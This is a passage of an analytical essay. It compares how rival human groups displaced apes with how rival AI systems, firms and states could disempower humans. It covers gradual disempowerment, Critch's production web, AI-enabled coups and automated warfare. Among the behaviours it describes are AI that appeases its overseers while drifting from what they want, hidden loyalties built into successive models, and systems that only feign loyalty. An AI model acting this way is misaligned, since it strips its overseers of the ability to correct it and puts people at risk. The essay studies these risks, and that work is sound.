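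Standing between two empires helped the Great Lakes nations but hurt buffer states, probably partly because the rivals wanted different things. France wanted warriors and furs, which it couldn't get without willing partners. A state that wants a buffer's territory, or wants to deny it to a rival, doesn't need the inhabitants to agree. Weak parties can sometimes change what rivals want from them, as Ethiopia did during the partition of Africa by buying their rifles.

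In her later book, *State Death*, Fazal allows for rare cases in which something limits the neighbours' means or motives. Siam, now Thailand, may be one. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina and gave up large territories to both empires. It survived partly because Britain and France agreed in 1896 that neither would send troops into its central river valley without the other's consent. As in the Korean strip, an agreement between the rivals helped protect the weak party.

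Violent state death almost stopped after 1945, despite the intense rivalry of the Cold War. Fazal attributes much of the change to new norms against conquest. If she is right, norms that most large states accept protect small states today more than the large states' distrust of one another does.

### A three-way duel

A puzzle about a three-way duel lets us calculate how much rivalry helps the weakest party. The shooters are Weak, who hits with probability 1/3, Middle, who hits with probability 2/3, and Sure, who never misses. They fire in that order, repeatedly, until only one is alive. Each knows the others' accuracy and aims at the more dangerous opponent.

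Suppose that Weak deliberately misses its first shot. Middle then fires at Sure, because Sure would otherwise kill Middle.

- With chance 2/3, Middle kills Sure. Weak now faces Middle and has the first shot. If p is Weak's chance of winning this duel, then p = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)p, because both must miss for the duel to start again. So p = 3/7.
- With chance 1/3, Middle misses and Sure kills Middle. Weak gets one shot at Sure and wins with chance 1/3.

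Altogether Weak survives with chance

(2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63,

or about 40%. Middle survives 38% of the time and Sure only 22%, so the worst shot has the best chance of the three.

Weak would do worse by joining in. If it fired at Sure first, its chance of surviving would fall to 31%, because Middle would shoot at Weak next whenever Weak hit Sure. If it fired at Middle first, its chance would be 26%.

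Much of this advantage disappears if Weak can't get out of the way. Suppose that each time Middle and Sure fire at each other, there is also a 1/4 chance that the shot kills Weak. Weak must then survive one stray shot in the first case and two in the second:

(3/4)[(2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(3/4)(1/3)] = 31/112.

That is about 0.28. Middle's chance rises to 45%. With even a 3% risk from each stray shot, Weak is no longer the most likely survivor. Grauer's gorillas were in a far worse position, because the fighters lived in their forest and ate them.

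Weak's chance of surviving also depends on having a gun. Middle and Sure fight each other first, but the winner still has to deal with Weak. If Weak could hit only one time in twenty, it would survive less than 7% of the time by holding fire. If it were unarmed, it would always die, and rivalry between the others would only delay its death. Real rivals needn't fight until only one is left, and a winner might ignore a harmless bystander, although apes lost their forests without having to threaten anyone.

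Finally, Middle and Sure might agree to kill Weak before turning on each other. Weak's best reply would be to fire at Sure, but it would still survive only 5% of the time. Middle's chance of survival would rise from 38% to 43%, and Sure's from 22% to 52%. But the agreement would be hard to keep. If Weak misses and Middle's turn comes, Middle survives 22% of the time by keeping its promise and 38% of the time by breaking it and firing at Sure. Unless something makes the promise binding, Weak can still hope that one of them will break it.

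Rivalry therefore protects a weaker side as long as the rivals fear each other more than they fear it, they need something it can withhold, and it can stay out of the fighting. All three conditions can change when one rival wins or the two make peace. Rival AI-run factions would at first need a great deal from people, so people's position would be closer to that of the Great Lakes nations than to that of gorillas, at least until the factions could do without them.

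## What acting together adds

Governments have eradicated two diseases worldwide. Smallpox last spread naturally in 1977, and the last recorded case of rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and wild grazing animals, came in 2001. Both campaigns needed nearly every affected country to take part, including some that were enemies, whereas humans displaced the apes without such cooperation.

Eradication means removing every member of a population on purpose. The last few matter most to the people doing it, because any survivors could rebuild the population. When displacement is a side effect, nobody tracks how many remain. A logging company has no reason to search for the last chimpanzee in its forest, or to stop logging before that chimpanzee is gone.

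### Ending smallpox

Smallpox killed 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. It spread only between humans, so it would die out if each patient infected fewer than one other person on average. Suppose a patient infects five people where nobody is immune. If 80% are immune, the same patient infects only one and cases hold steady, and if more than 80% are immune, the disease dies out.

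Eradication fails if even one country does not eliminate the disease, as *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis* points out. A good average across countries is therefore not enough. Suppose nine countries immunise 90% of their people and a tenth, of equal size, immunises 60%. The average is 87%, but each patient in the tenth country still infects two others, so cases keep rising there and travellers can carry the disease abroad.

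The last country with a disease may also have too little reason to eliminate it. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* quotes the economist Scott Barrett's argument that this country will consider only its own benefit, although its success would rid the whole world of the disease. Its risk of infection also falls as other countries eliminate the disease.

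Vaccinating 80% of people was not enough to stop smallpox. India reached that goal in 1973 and still had 88,114 cases that year, according to *Herd immunity*, which links the continued spread to crowding. Poor vaccine was another problem. In India and in West and Central Africa, health workers gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, and smallpox kept spreading. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore turned to searching for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each patient. This worked even where far fewer than 80% were immune, but it relied on governments to let the searchers in and report what they found.

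The smallpox campaign began with a Soviet resolution at the World Health Assembly in 1959. *Smallpox Eradication* recounts that WHO received few staff and little money for it over the next eight years. The United States at first opposed it. D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who later led the campaign, says in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that his country got involved indirectly, through a trial of a measles vaccine in what is now Burkina Faso. By the time WHO intensified the campaign in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson was backing work against smallpox in West and Central Africa. The Soviet Union, which had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, supplied much of the donated vaccine.

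The United States and the Soviet Union formed a bloc against smallpox while remaining enemies on most other matters. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union was even developing smallpox as a weapon in the same years.

The smallpox campaign cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979. The Center for Global Development puts the total at $98 million from international donors and $200 million from the countries that still had smallpox, and calculates that the United States now saves the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimates that the benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Yet the money nearly ran out, and Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* quotes the campaign's leaders, who wrote that "success was never a certainty" even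 shortly before the last cases.

This gives some support to both sides of the argument about whether rival AI systems would ally against humans. Kokotajlo is right that bitter rivals can make a limited deal against a third party. But this deal took years to get going and remained short of money, even though it was cheap, hugely profitable and gave neither rival an advantage. Hanson's doubts about how easily coalitions form also look reasonable, at least for coalitions of human governments.

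### Stopping too early

An outbreak of rinderpest in the late 19th century killed an estimated 90% of Africa's cattle and contributed to famine. From the early 1960s, an African vaccination campaign called JP15 reduced the disease to a few sporadic outbreaks. Support ended in 1979, and rinderpest spread widely again in five of the participating countries. A second campaign began in 1986 and took another 15 years, according to *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants*.

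Mass vaccination against rinderpest had failed in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan, where herders moved around and governments had little money. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System* attributes the eventual success there to a switch towards targeting communities known to have the disease. The Food and Agriculture Organization announced in 2011 that rinderpest had been eradicated. Some laboratories still hold the virus, and *Protection of Cattle against Rinderpest by Vaccination* considers an accidental release the most likely way for it to return.

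Removing a virus takes this much cooperation because one patient in an unprotected city can start an epidemic within weeks. Chimpanzees, by contrast, breed so slowly that survivors in one valley can't repopulate a region for generations, so hunters and farmers can displace them more or less permanently without acting everywhere at once.

Eradication also takes less cooperation when the whole population lives in one place, as the Tapanuli orangutan's does. The Indonesian government could wipe out the species on its own.

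### The recovery of mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas live in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and in the Bwindi forest, which is mostly in Uganda. The Virunga population fell from 275 in 1971 to 254 in 1981, then rose to 320 in 1989, 380 in 2003 and 604 in 2016.

In 2018, survey teams searched Bwindi and a small adjoining reserve twice, collecting dung from nests and identifying individual gorillas from its DNA. They found 459, compared with an estimated 400 in 2011. Greater Virunga Transboundary Collaboration's *Bwindi-Sarambwe mountain gorilla population grows to 459* (2019) combined the latest counts of the two mountain gorilla populations for a total of 1,063. A Ugandan official said that preliminary results from a newer census show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation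 efforts* (2026).

Ordinary protection does not seem to have been enough. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared two sets of gorillas on the same volcanoes between 1967 and 2008. Patrols protected both sets, and by the end of the study they removed more than 1,500 snares a year. The Virunga parks then had over 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, more than 20 times the global average. One set was also habituated, or accustomed to people. Researchers or park staff monitored these groups closely, and in later years guarded each one throughout the day. Vets treated gorillas with life-threatening wounds or illnesses.

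The habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, after allowing for movement between them and the unhabituated gorillas, which declined by 0.7% a year. At those rates, the habituated gorillas would double in number in about 17 years and the others would halve in about a century.

Robbins and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap was due to veterinary treatment. They recalculated the growth rate as if all 112 treatments had ended in death, which reduced it from 4.1% to 2.2%. This drop of 1.9 percentage points is 40% of the 4.8-point gap between the two sets. The estimate is an upper limit, because some of the treated gorillas would have recovered anyway. The researchers attribute most of the rest of the gap to closer protection from poachers.

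That last step relies on ruling out other explanations. Robbins and colleagues found no sign that food supply or group size limited breeding, but nobody assigned gorillas to the two sets at random. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns* notes that vegetation differences may explain some of the variation in growth across the volcanoes. It also attributes almost all of the population's later increase to habituated groups, which fits the original finding.

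The three governments deserve only part of the credit. They signed a treaty on conservation in the region in 2015, after most of the measured growth had happened. Rwanda and Uganda had both sent troops into Congo in the 1990s, and their armies fought each other there in 2000. Militias shot 15 of the 26 habituated gorillas that people killed during the study. Robbins and colleagues think the losses would have been far greater if local people had traditionally eaten gorillas, or if the warring parties had not recognised the value of tourism. So the gorillas benefited both from cooperation among park staff, vets and charities and from the fact that each warring party had a reason to leave them alone.

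Smaller groups can protect apes too. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that populations of Grauer's gorillas have remained fairly stable in two community-managed areas of Congo despite the turmoil around them. A village can protect the gorillas in its own forest even if the next village doesn't, but a country can't keep smallpox out for good while its neighbour has an epidemic.

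But protection has to continue indefinitely. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox once it was gone, whereas the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if people stopped protecting them, according to the gorilla assessment.

### Bans that some people ignore

Suppose a population of 1,000 chimpanzees would grow by 20 a year without hunting, but ten groups of hunters each kill five a year. The population falls by 30 in the first year. If nine groups stop, it grows by 15 instead. But the tenth group now has less competition in the forest and can sell to the other groups' customers. If it then kills 25 a year, the population shrinks again. A park can fail in the same way when the people it shuts out move next door, as charcoal traders did when M23 closed Virunga to them.

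International trade bans can give dealers time to stock up before they take effect. CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, bars nearly all commercial trade in the species on its strictest list, but governments propose changes to the list 9 to 15 months before they take effect. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, examined 133 species that had moved onto this list from a less strict one. Records of illegal trade existed for 89 of them, and for 23 of those the trade peaked within about a year of the change.

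The peaks don't prove that bans backfire. A stricter listing makes some legal trade illegal, so the records could show a rise even if dealers sold no more animals than before, and the other 66 species had no such peak. Still, the finding suggests that a ban without enforcement can draw attention to a species at the worst time.

### Whether anyone takes the last ones

Uncoordinated hunting might stop by itself before a species is gone. As with felling in the logging model, each catch costs more as the animals become scarce, until hunting no longer pays. Courchamp and colleagues argue that this protection fails if people pay more for a species because it is rare.

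Suppose x is the share of the original population still alive, and catching one animal costs $100/x. At a fixed price of $500 per animal, hunting stops being profitable when 20% of the population is left. Now suppose the price is instead $(400 + 4/x²), which rises steeply as the animals become rare.

| Share left | Cost of catching one | Price when rarity adds value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $404 |
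| 20% | $500 | $500 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $800 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 2% | $5,000 | $10,400 |

Hunting still stops being profitable at 20%. But if an epidemic or a new plantation pushes the species below 5%, hunting becomes profitable again, and more so with every animal killed, so the hunters take the rest. If buyers cared somewhat more about rarity, with a 7 in place of the 4, the price would exceed the cost of hunting at every population level.

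Courchamp and colleagues call this the anthropogenic Allee effect. In an ordinary Allee effect, a species does worse as its numbers fall, for instance because its members can't find mates. Here, human demand causes the harm.

The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, may be an example of a species wiped out by people who were not acting together. People killed great auks for food and feathers until few remained. Ornithologists and museum administrators then became eager for skins and eggs, which hastened the bird's extinction. In 1844 fishermen killed the last known breeding pair on an island off Iceland, to sell to a dealer. The collectors had no common plan and competed with one another for specimens.

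Evidence for the general theory is weaker. Courchamp and colleagues showed that rarer butterflies, hunting trophies and exotic pets cost more, but this could also be because rare animals are expensive to find. *Fatal attraction*, a follow-up study, acknowledged that the original work had not shown whether people value rarity itself.

Two simpler mechanisms probably matter more for apes. *Primates in peril* notes that hunters may shoot a rare animal when they come across it while looking for something common. Antelope and other game make the trip worthwhile, so it doesn't matter how long it would take to find the last gorilla. And a company that clears forest for oil palms spends no more per hectare when the forest holds few apes. Becoming harder to find doesn't protect apes in either case, because no one has to search for them. That may be why the chimpanzees of Duékoué could disappear entirely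 without anyone setting out to eradicate them.

Apes are more likely to survive where few people go. A united campaign to kill every ape would send people into those places too.

### Who could call a halt

A united stronger side can do more harm or more good, because it can share costs, search everywhere and punish members who refuse to cooperate. It can also decide to stop. If a single authority had controlled all the logging and hunting in Central Africa, it could have ended both with one order, though it might never have given one.

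When many separate actors do the harm, nobody can order them all to stop. They could stop together only with an agreement and some way to enforce it, which is the unity they lacked. The smallpox campaign suggests that such unity can take years to build, even when everyone would gain from it.

A single hostile AI system might hunt down every survivor, but people would have one decision-maker to persuade or defeat. Competing AI-run firms might leave some people alive on land that no firm wanted, but no single firm could give back the rest of the land.

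## How rival AI systems and factions could disempower humans

Rival groups of humans could displace apes partly because none of them needed the apes. AI systems still need people to make their chips and run their power stations, and governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Rival AI systems could displace humans in the same way only after this dependence had ended. If the argument from the apes is right, the AI systems would not have to agree on anything to do so.

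### When nobody needs people

The best-known account of how dependence could end comes from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, who in 2025 called the process gradual disempowerment. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by voting, buying and protesting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
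3. If AI systems take over that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system lead to losses in others, for instance when rich companies pay for laws that make them richer.
6. If the losses pile up, people may end up disempowered, and perhaps even unable to keep themselves alive.

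Workers stay at home if their employer doesn't pay them, and a government that loses the loyalty of its army may fall. Nobody designed this dependence on people to protect them, so it could disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

| Step | Who decides | Must AI systems cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with cheaper AI systems | Each firm, under pressure from rivals | No |
| Wages shrink as a share of national income | Nobody | No |
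| Governments come to live mainly on taxes from AI and its owners | Each government | No |
| Governments replace officials and soldiers | Each government, under pressure from other states | No |
| Strikes, protests and refusals to serve lose their force | Nobody | No |
| People try to reverse the change and fail | Owners, rulers or AI systems that resist | Only if no single one of them could block it |

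People routinely delegate decisions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the danger in permanently losing any realistic way to take them back. AI systems might act as a bloc and refuse to hand power back. But even without such a bloc, people could fail to regain power, because a country that switched off its AI systems would be at the mercy of a rival that kept its own running.

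Kulveit and his colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered if their share of wealth and influence falls, even if they live better than before. They are absolutely disempowered if they can no longer get what they need.

Relative disempowerment becomes absolute when machines compete with people for the same resources, as farmers competed with apes for forest. Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 units of income. If the economy grows 50-fold while their share falls to 3%, they receive 150 units and, at unchanged prices, can buy 2.5 times as much as before. But if AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy until everything people need costs four times as much, those 150 units buy only what 37.5 used to, less than the 60 workers started with.

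### Governments that live on AI

Economists have begun to estimate how automation would affect taxes. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled European Union economies, where governments tax wages more heavily than capital income and use taxes to fund schools and health care. In their main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in private firms and 2.5 points in public services.

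Output grows by 12%, and tax receipts rise. But income shifts from wages to capital, so if public services grow with demand, the budget deficit widens by nearly 1% of the economy's value added. If governments hold services at their existing level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5%. So a government short of money has a reason to keep people from sharing fully in the growth.

The model assumes that everyone keeps working, so it is still far from describing a state that doesn't need its people. Wages rise in the model because automation makes the economy more productive, but they fall if the amount of capital is fixed.

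*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a British economy that has largely automated. In the simulation, ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from AI, because British firms deduct the licence fees they pay for AI systems and competition removes most of their remaining profit. To tax AI income, the government needs a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the licence fees as they leave the country.

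A government that lived on such a tax might have less reason to look after its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares it to states that live on oil, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public services and jobs for citizens. But Saudi citizens can't vote their rulers out. So the oil states are better evidence that people lose influence than that they become poor when a government doesn't need their taxes. The comparison is also imperfect, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

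The same paper recommends taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. The tax might well help people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the state less dependent on taxing its citizens, as oil states are.

Critics have doubted both that gradual disempowerment would happen and that it would be bad. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his colleagues include the feedback that would worsen disempowerment but not the opposition it would provoke. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An official who retires in favor of a better adviser loses little, but a citizen loses a lot if the new adviser answers only to the president.

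### Firms that trade among themselves

It is not obvious why human owners would let firms they still controlled stop serving them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) described how this could happen in a story he called the production web.

In the story, competing technology companies develop AI tools that can manage a business. Firms that adopt them make decisions and deals faster, so firms that don't fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with one another, and eventually they can operate without anything from companies outside the group. They replace nearly all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

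Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to win a legal case against the firms, because the main test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure the firms are working against them, they rely on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

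Critch retells the story with different details, but the ending is always the same. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to avoid being left behind. In another version, regulators demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries adopt looser rules to attract them, and stricter countries have to loosen theirs too or decline economically. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front.

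The firms do cooperate, since every sale is an agreement between a buyer and a seller. But their agreements cover things like steel and electricity, much as plantation companies respect one another's land titles without any agreement about orangutans. In the fastest version of the story, three automated organisations that are covering the Earth with factories agree to divide the planet to avoid a conflict. The deal is between rivals, like those European powers made over Africa, and people would have been no safer without it.

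### Would aligned firms do this?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that the firms in the story must already be misaligned. He argued that a firm whose AI managers did what shareholders wanted would also automate, trade and grow, but would spend its wealth on whatever the shareholders asked for, including food and air. If the company was heading for disaster, an aligned chief executive would explain this to the board.

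Christiano also thought that competition was too weak to drive out owners who cared about something besides growth. Suppose the average owner saves and invests 99% of their income, while another saves 95% and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is only about a third. In that case, the 5% this owner spends each year would by then be more than 300 times their entire starting income.

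Critch replied that boards would give up control voluntarily. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board so that its members can correct it. These meetings slow the company down, and competitors have stopped holding them, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI may warn that it will then serve the board less well. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they never agree to do so, and antitrust law may hinder such an agreement.

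Christiano sees a system that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants as a central example of misalignment. This part of the dispute is partly about how to define misalignment, because an AI that obeys an order to stop asking questions is doing what its owners told it, even if they later regret the result. The more important disagreement is about how much time and effort it takes to stay in control. A company gains little by skipping oversight if one meeting a month is enough, but if people need a week to check each decision and rival companies decide in seconds, the careful company may not survive.

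Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output, and they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they themselves were about to die. Critch still put the chance at 10% or more that at least two cultures would race each other into giving up control this century until humanity died out. He gave at most about 3% to a world takeover by a single actor. These were personal guesses from 2021, but they suggest that Critch considered disunited AI more dangerous than united AI.

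Later in the exchange, Critch suggested that the parts of rival societies devoted to production would cooperate very well with one another and together overwhelm the societies they belonged to. His story is more convincing without this claim, which would make it depend on unity. Christiano saw no reason to expect such cooperation, because an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would lose out to one that sold it.

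Critch gives a plausible reason why competing boards might let their AI systems become less and less aligned, and misaligned firms could ruin people without uniting. But he doesn't show that competition alone would ruin the owners of firms that stay aligned, and Christiano is probably right that it wouldn't.

However, Christiano's objection applies only to shareholders. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own about nine-tenths of household-held shares. A firm could serve its shareholders perfectly and still outbid everyone else for land and electricity.

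### Rulers who need fewer supporters

Even rulers who ignore voters have needed other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

AI could remove this obstacle, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey the commander-in-chief, which might sound reasonable. The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that each generation builds into the next, including the systems an army eventually buys. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to hack an army's weapons or design new ones. The plotters would not have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few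 battalions when other units did not intervene.

To carry out a coup, the AI systems within one faction would have to act together, but those of rival companies and foreign states would not need to take part.

Rivalry between states could help coup plotters, because an army that fears falling behind may deploy AI weapons before anyone has properly tested whom they obey. Rivalry inside a country has the opposite effect. Forethought considers a coup significantly more likely if only one project develops the most advanced AI. It recommends that armies buy their AI from several suppliers and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to seize power. A country with many competing AI companies may therefore be safer from a coup but more exposed to the pressures Critch describes.

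A government that came to power this way could last a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human supporters can abandon a dictator, whereas a regime could save a copy of a loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

All of this assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking. A coup without human soldiers would also need robots that can fully replace them. Forethought said in its April 2025 report that this required much more advanced AI than existed at the time.

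### When some humans win

After such a coup, a human would still be giving the orders, so it would be misleading to say that AI had disempowered humanity. The stronger side would be AI systems and the people who command them, and the weaker side would be everyone else, whereas the comparison with apes puts all humans on one side. The closest precedent is probably one human group's conquest of another, except that conquerors have usually needed their subjects' labour.

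The winning group could also shrink. A general who helps a president seize power is useful only until AI systems can plan a campaign equally well. Forethought warns that a ruler could eventually replace even their closest allies with AI systems. If those systems had only pretended to be loyal, the ruler would then lose power too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that scenarios of the kind Kulveit describes are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But these categories overlap, so the estimate depends partly on how one classifies cases that fit more than one. For example, a government that has already replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI for ordinary competitive reasons is much easier for one person to take over.

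### Wars between automated armies

Factions using AI could also harm people by fighting one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to think in a crisis.

One worry is that states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have said they won't, but the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system called the "dead hand", and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a state might start a war just to stop a rival from building more powerful AI first.

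Critch describes what he calls a flash war. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks by the other and set it to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

The two AI systems in this story are enemies throughout. They also kill people in countries that had no part in the conflict, just as stray shots could kill Weak in the three-way duel.

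Shulman found this kind of story hard to believe, because leaders would have to hand over an irreversible decision to a system that couldn't foresee the danger. An AI good enough to earn that much trust should also be able to warn them. This is a fair point, but leaders might trust a system with nuclear weapons because it had done well at everything else they had tried it on.

### Two hostile states

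The effects on taxes, armies and administration can build on one another. Suppose two hostile states, Norland and Sorland, each have a national income of 100. In each state, workers earn 60 and pay 40% of it in tax. The owners of capital receive the other 40 and pay 20%. Each government collects 24 + 8 = 32. It spends 20 on services such as health care and schools, and 12 on its army and administration. Most citizens own little or no capital.

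Norland then lets its firms automate. National income doubles to 200, but wages fall to 30. At the old tax rates the government collects 12 from wages and 34 from capital, and it has to decide who gets the extra revenue.

| | Before | Army gets the gain | Citizens get the gain | Citizens get the gain, and capital tax rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 32 | 46 | 46 | 63 |
| Army and administration | 12 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
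| Services | 20 | 20 | 34 | 51 |
| Workers' pay after tax, plus services | 56 | 38 | 52 | 69 |

Norland could use the gains from automation to make its citizens better off, but it fears Sorland, so it spends them on its army instead. Sorland could match Norland's army only by cutting services from 20 to 6, so it automates too. Each government now spends 26 on its army and administration, and neither is safer than when both spent 12. A treaty between them could have saved the extra 14 for each country's citizens. The two countries' AI systems have had no dealings with each other.

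Next, Norland replaces four-fifths of its soldiers with autonomous weapons because the weapons react faster, and Sorland does the same. Fewer citizens die in border fighting. But neither government now has to persuade hundreds of thousands of families that a war is worth fighting, or worry that its troops will refuse to fire on a crowd.

In the past, war often made governments more dependent on ordinary people. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to millions of women, partly in recognition of their contribution to the First World War. People who had no part in a war would have less power to demand anything afterwards.

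Both governments then automate tax collection, benefits and much of policing to free more money for weapons. Citizens may get faster and fairer decisions. But officials can no longer halt the government's work by striking, and few remain who could refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it.

So far, citizens can still vote out a government that neglects them. Suppose Norland's president now cancels the election, cuts services from 20 to 10, and spends the difference on power stations for military AI. Citizens have little left to threaten the president with, because taxes on wages provide only about a quarter of revenue, down from three-quarters before automation, and the army and the offices run without citizens' labor.

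Sorland's government may keep treating its people well, but that leaves it less to spend on defence. If Norland then conquers Sorland, Sorland's citizens come under a ruler who needs them even less than their own government did, and Norland's citizens gain nothing from the victory.

This resembles the pair of AI-run states that Scientific American imagined, but it starts earlier, when humans still govern and AI systems do as they are told. The president may eventually let AI systems make most decisions because Sorland's systems decide too quickly for any person to keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this sort of outcome a gradual aligned AI takeover, in which each system follows someone's intentions but competition leads people to hand over more and more power.

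The example depends heavily on its assumptions. If wages rose, as they do in the main model by Bastani and colleagues, the government would still collect a good deal of tax from workers. If most citizens owned shares in the automated firms, they would gain directly from the growth. Much of the damage also comes from the president's decision to cancel the election, which automation makes easier to get away with but doesn't force.

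### How far delegation has gone

Governments have taken only small steps along this path, and people remain responsible for most of them. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister made an AI system called Diella the minister for public procurement, though the official decree made him responsible for it. The US tax agency lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI could help it collect taxes despite the loss. His suggestion expressed a hope, since the staff left before anyone had shown that AI could replace them.

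Armies have moved some soldiers out of the most dangerous places but still need them to fight. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. People operated the machines remotely, and Ukraine still had to conscript large numbers of men.

AI development itself has probably gone further in relying on AI. Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. A company that can develop AI with few human researchers has fewer people who could object to what it builds.

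*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Such distortion differs from what Kulveit describes, since a person can take bad advice from a chatbot and still have a job and a vote. Kulveit also expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If so, early job losses may look like ordinary competition from better-equipped colleagues.

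People could easily miss a gradual loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armies might not detect small reductions in human control until they have given up authority, and notes that researchers still lack a formal definition of what to look for.

How much control people keep depends on whether they can take tasks back from AI, not just on how many tasks it performs. A tax office that lets AI assess every return is still in control if its staff can check the results and overrule them, but it has much less control once none of them know how to assess a return.

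## Whether competition, law and ownership would protect humans

People facing AI systems start with advantages that apes never had. They build and own the systems, they can bargain, courts enforce their claims, and they can anticipate threats. If these advantages last, rival AI-run firms and states might never displace people the way rival groups of humans displaced apes.

### Switching to a rival

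In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that competition would protect people because AI systems would hurt them mainly through roles taken over from humans, such as employer or landlord, where people can already switch to a rival. A tenant with a bad landlord can move, and although an AI landlord may be cleverer than the tenant, the tenant will have an AI adviser. He adds that people have lived for centuries alongside firms and governments far more intelligent than any individual, and don't seem much worse off for it.

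Hanson treats loss of control the same way. If an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm could do more damage before its investors cut off its supplies, but human managers sometimes defy owners too, and this rarely threatens other firms. Hanson thinks liability insurance is enough for cars and planes, which can hurt bystanders.

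He also doubts that preparing far in advance is worthwhile. Engineers have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it works, and money invested now will pay for more research later. At 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $2.7 million in 20 years. But waiting works only if the warning signs come while people can still act on them.

Competition protects people who have something the competitors want. Suppose ten AI-run companies own all the flats in a town. None of them can charge a tenant much more than the others. But if data-centre operators offer twice what the land is worth as housing, all ten will sell, and the tenants will have no other landlord to switch to. The tenants' AI advisers could explain the problem, but the tenants still couldn't afford enough rent to match the offer.

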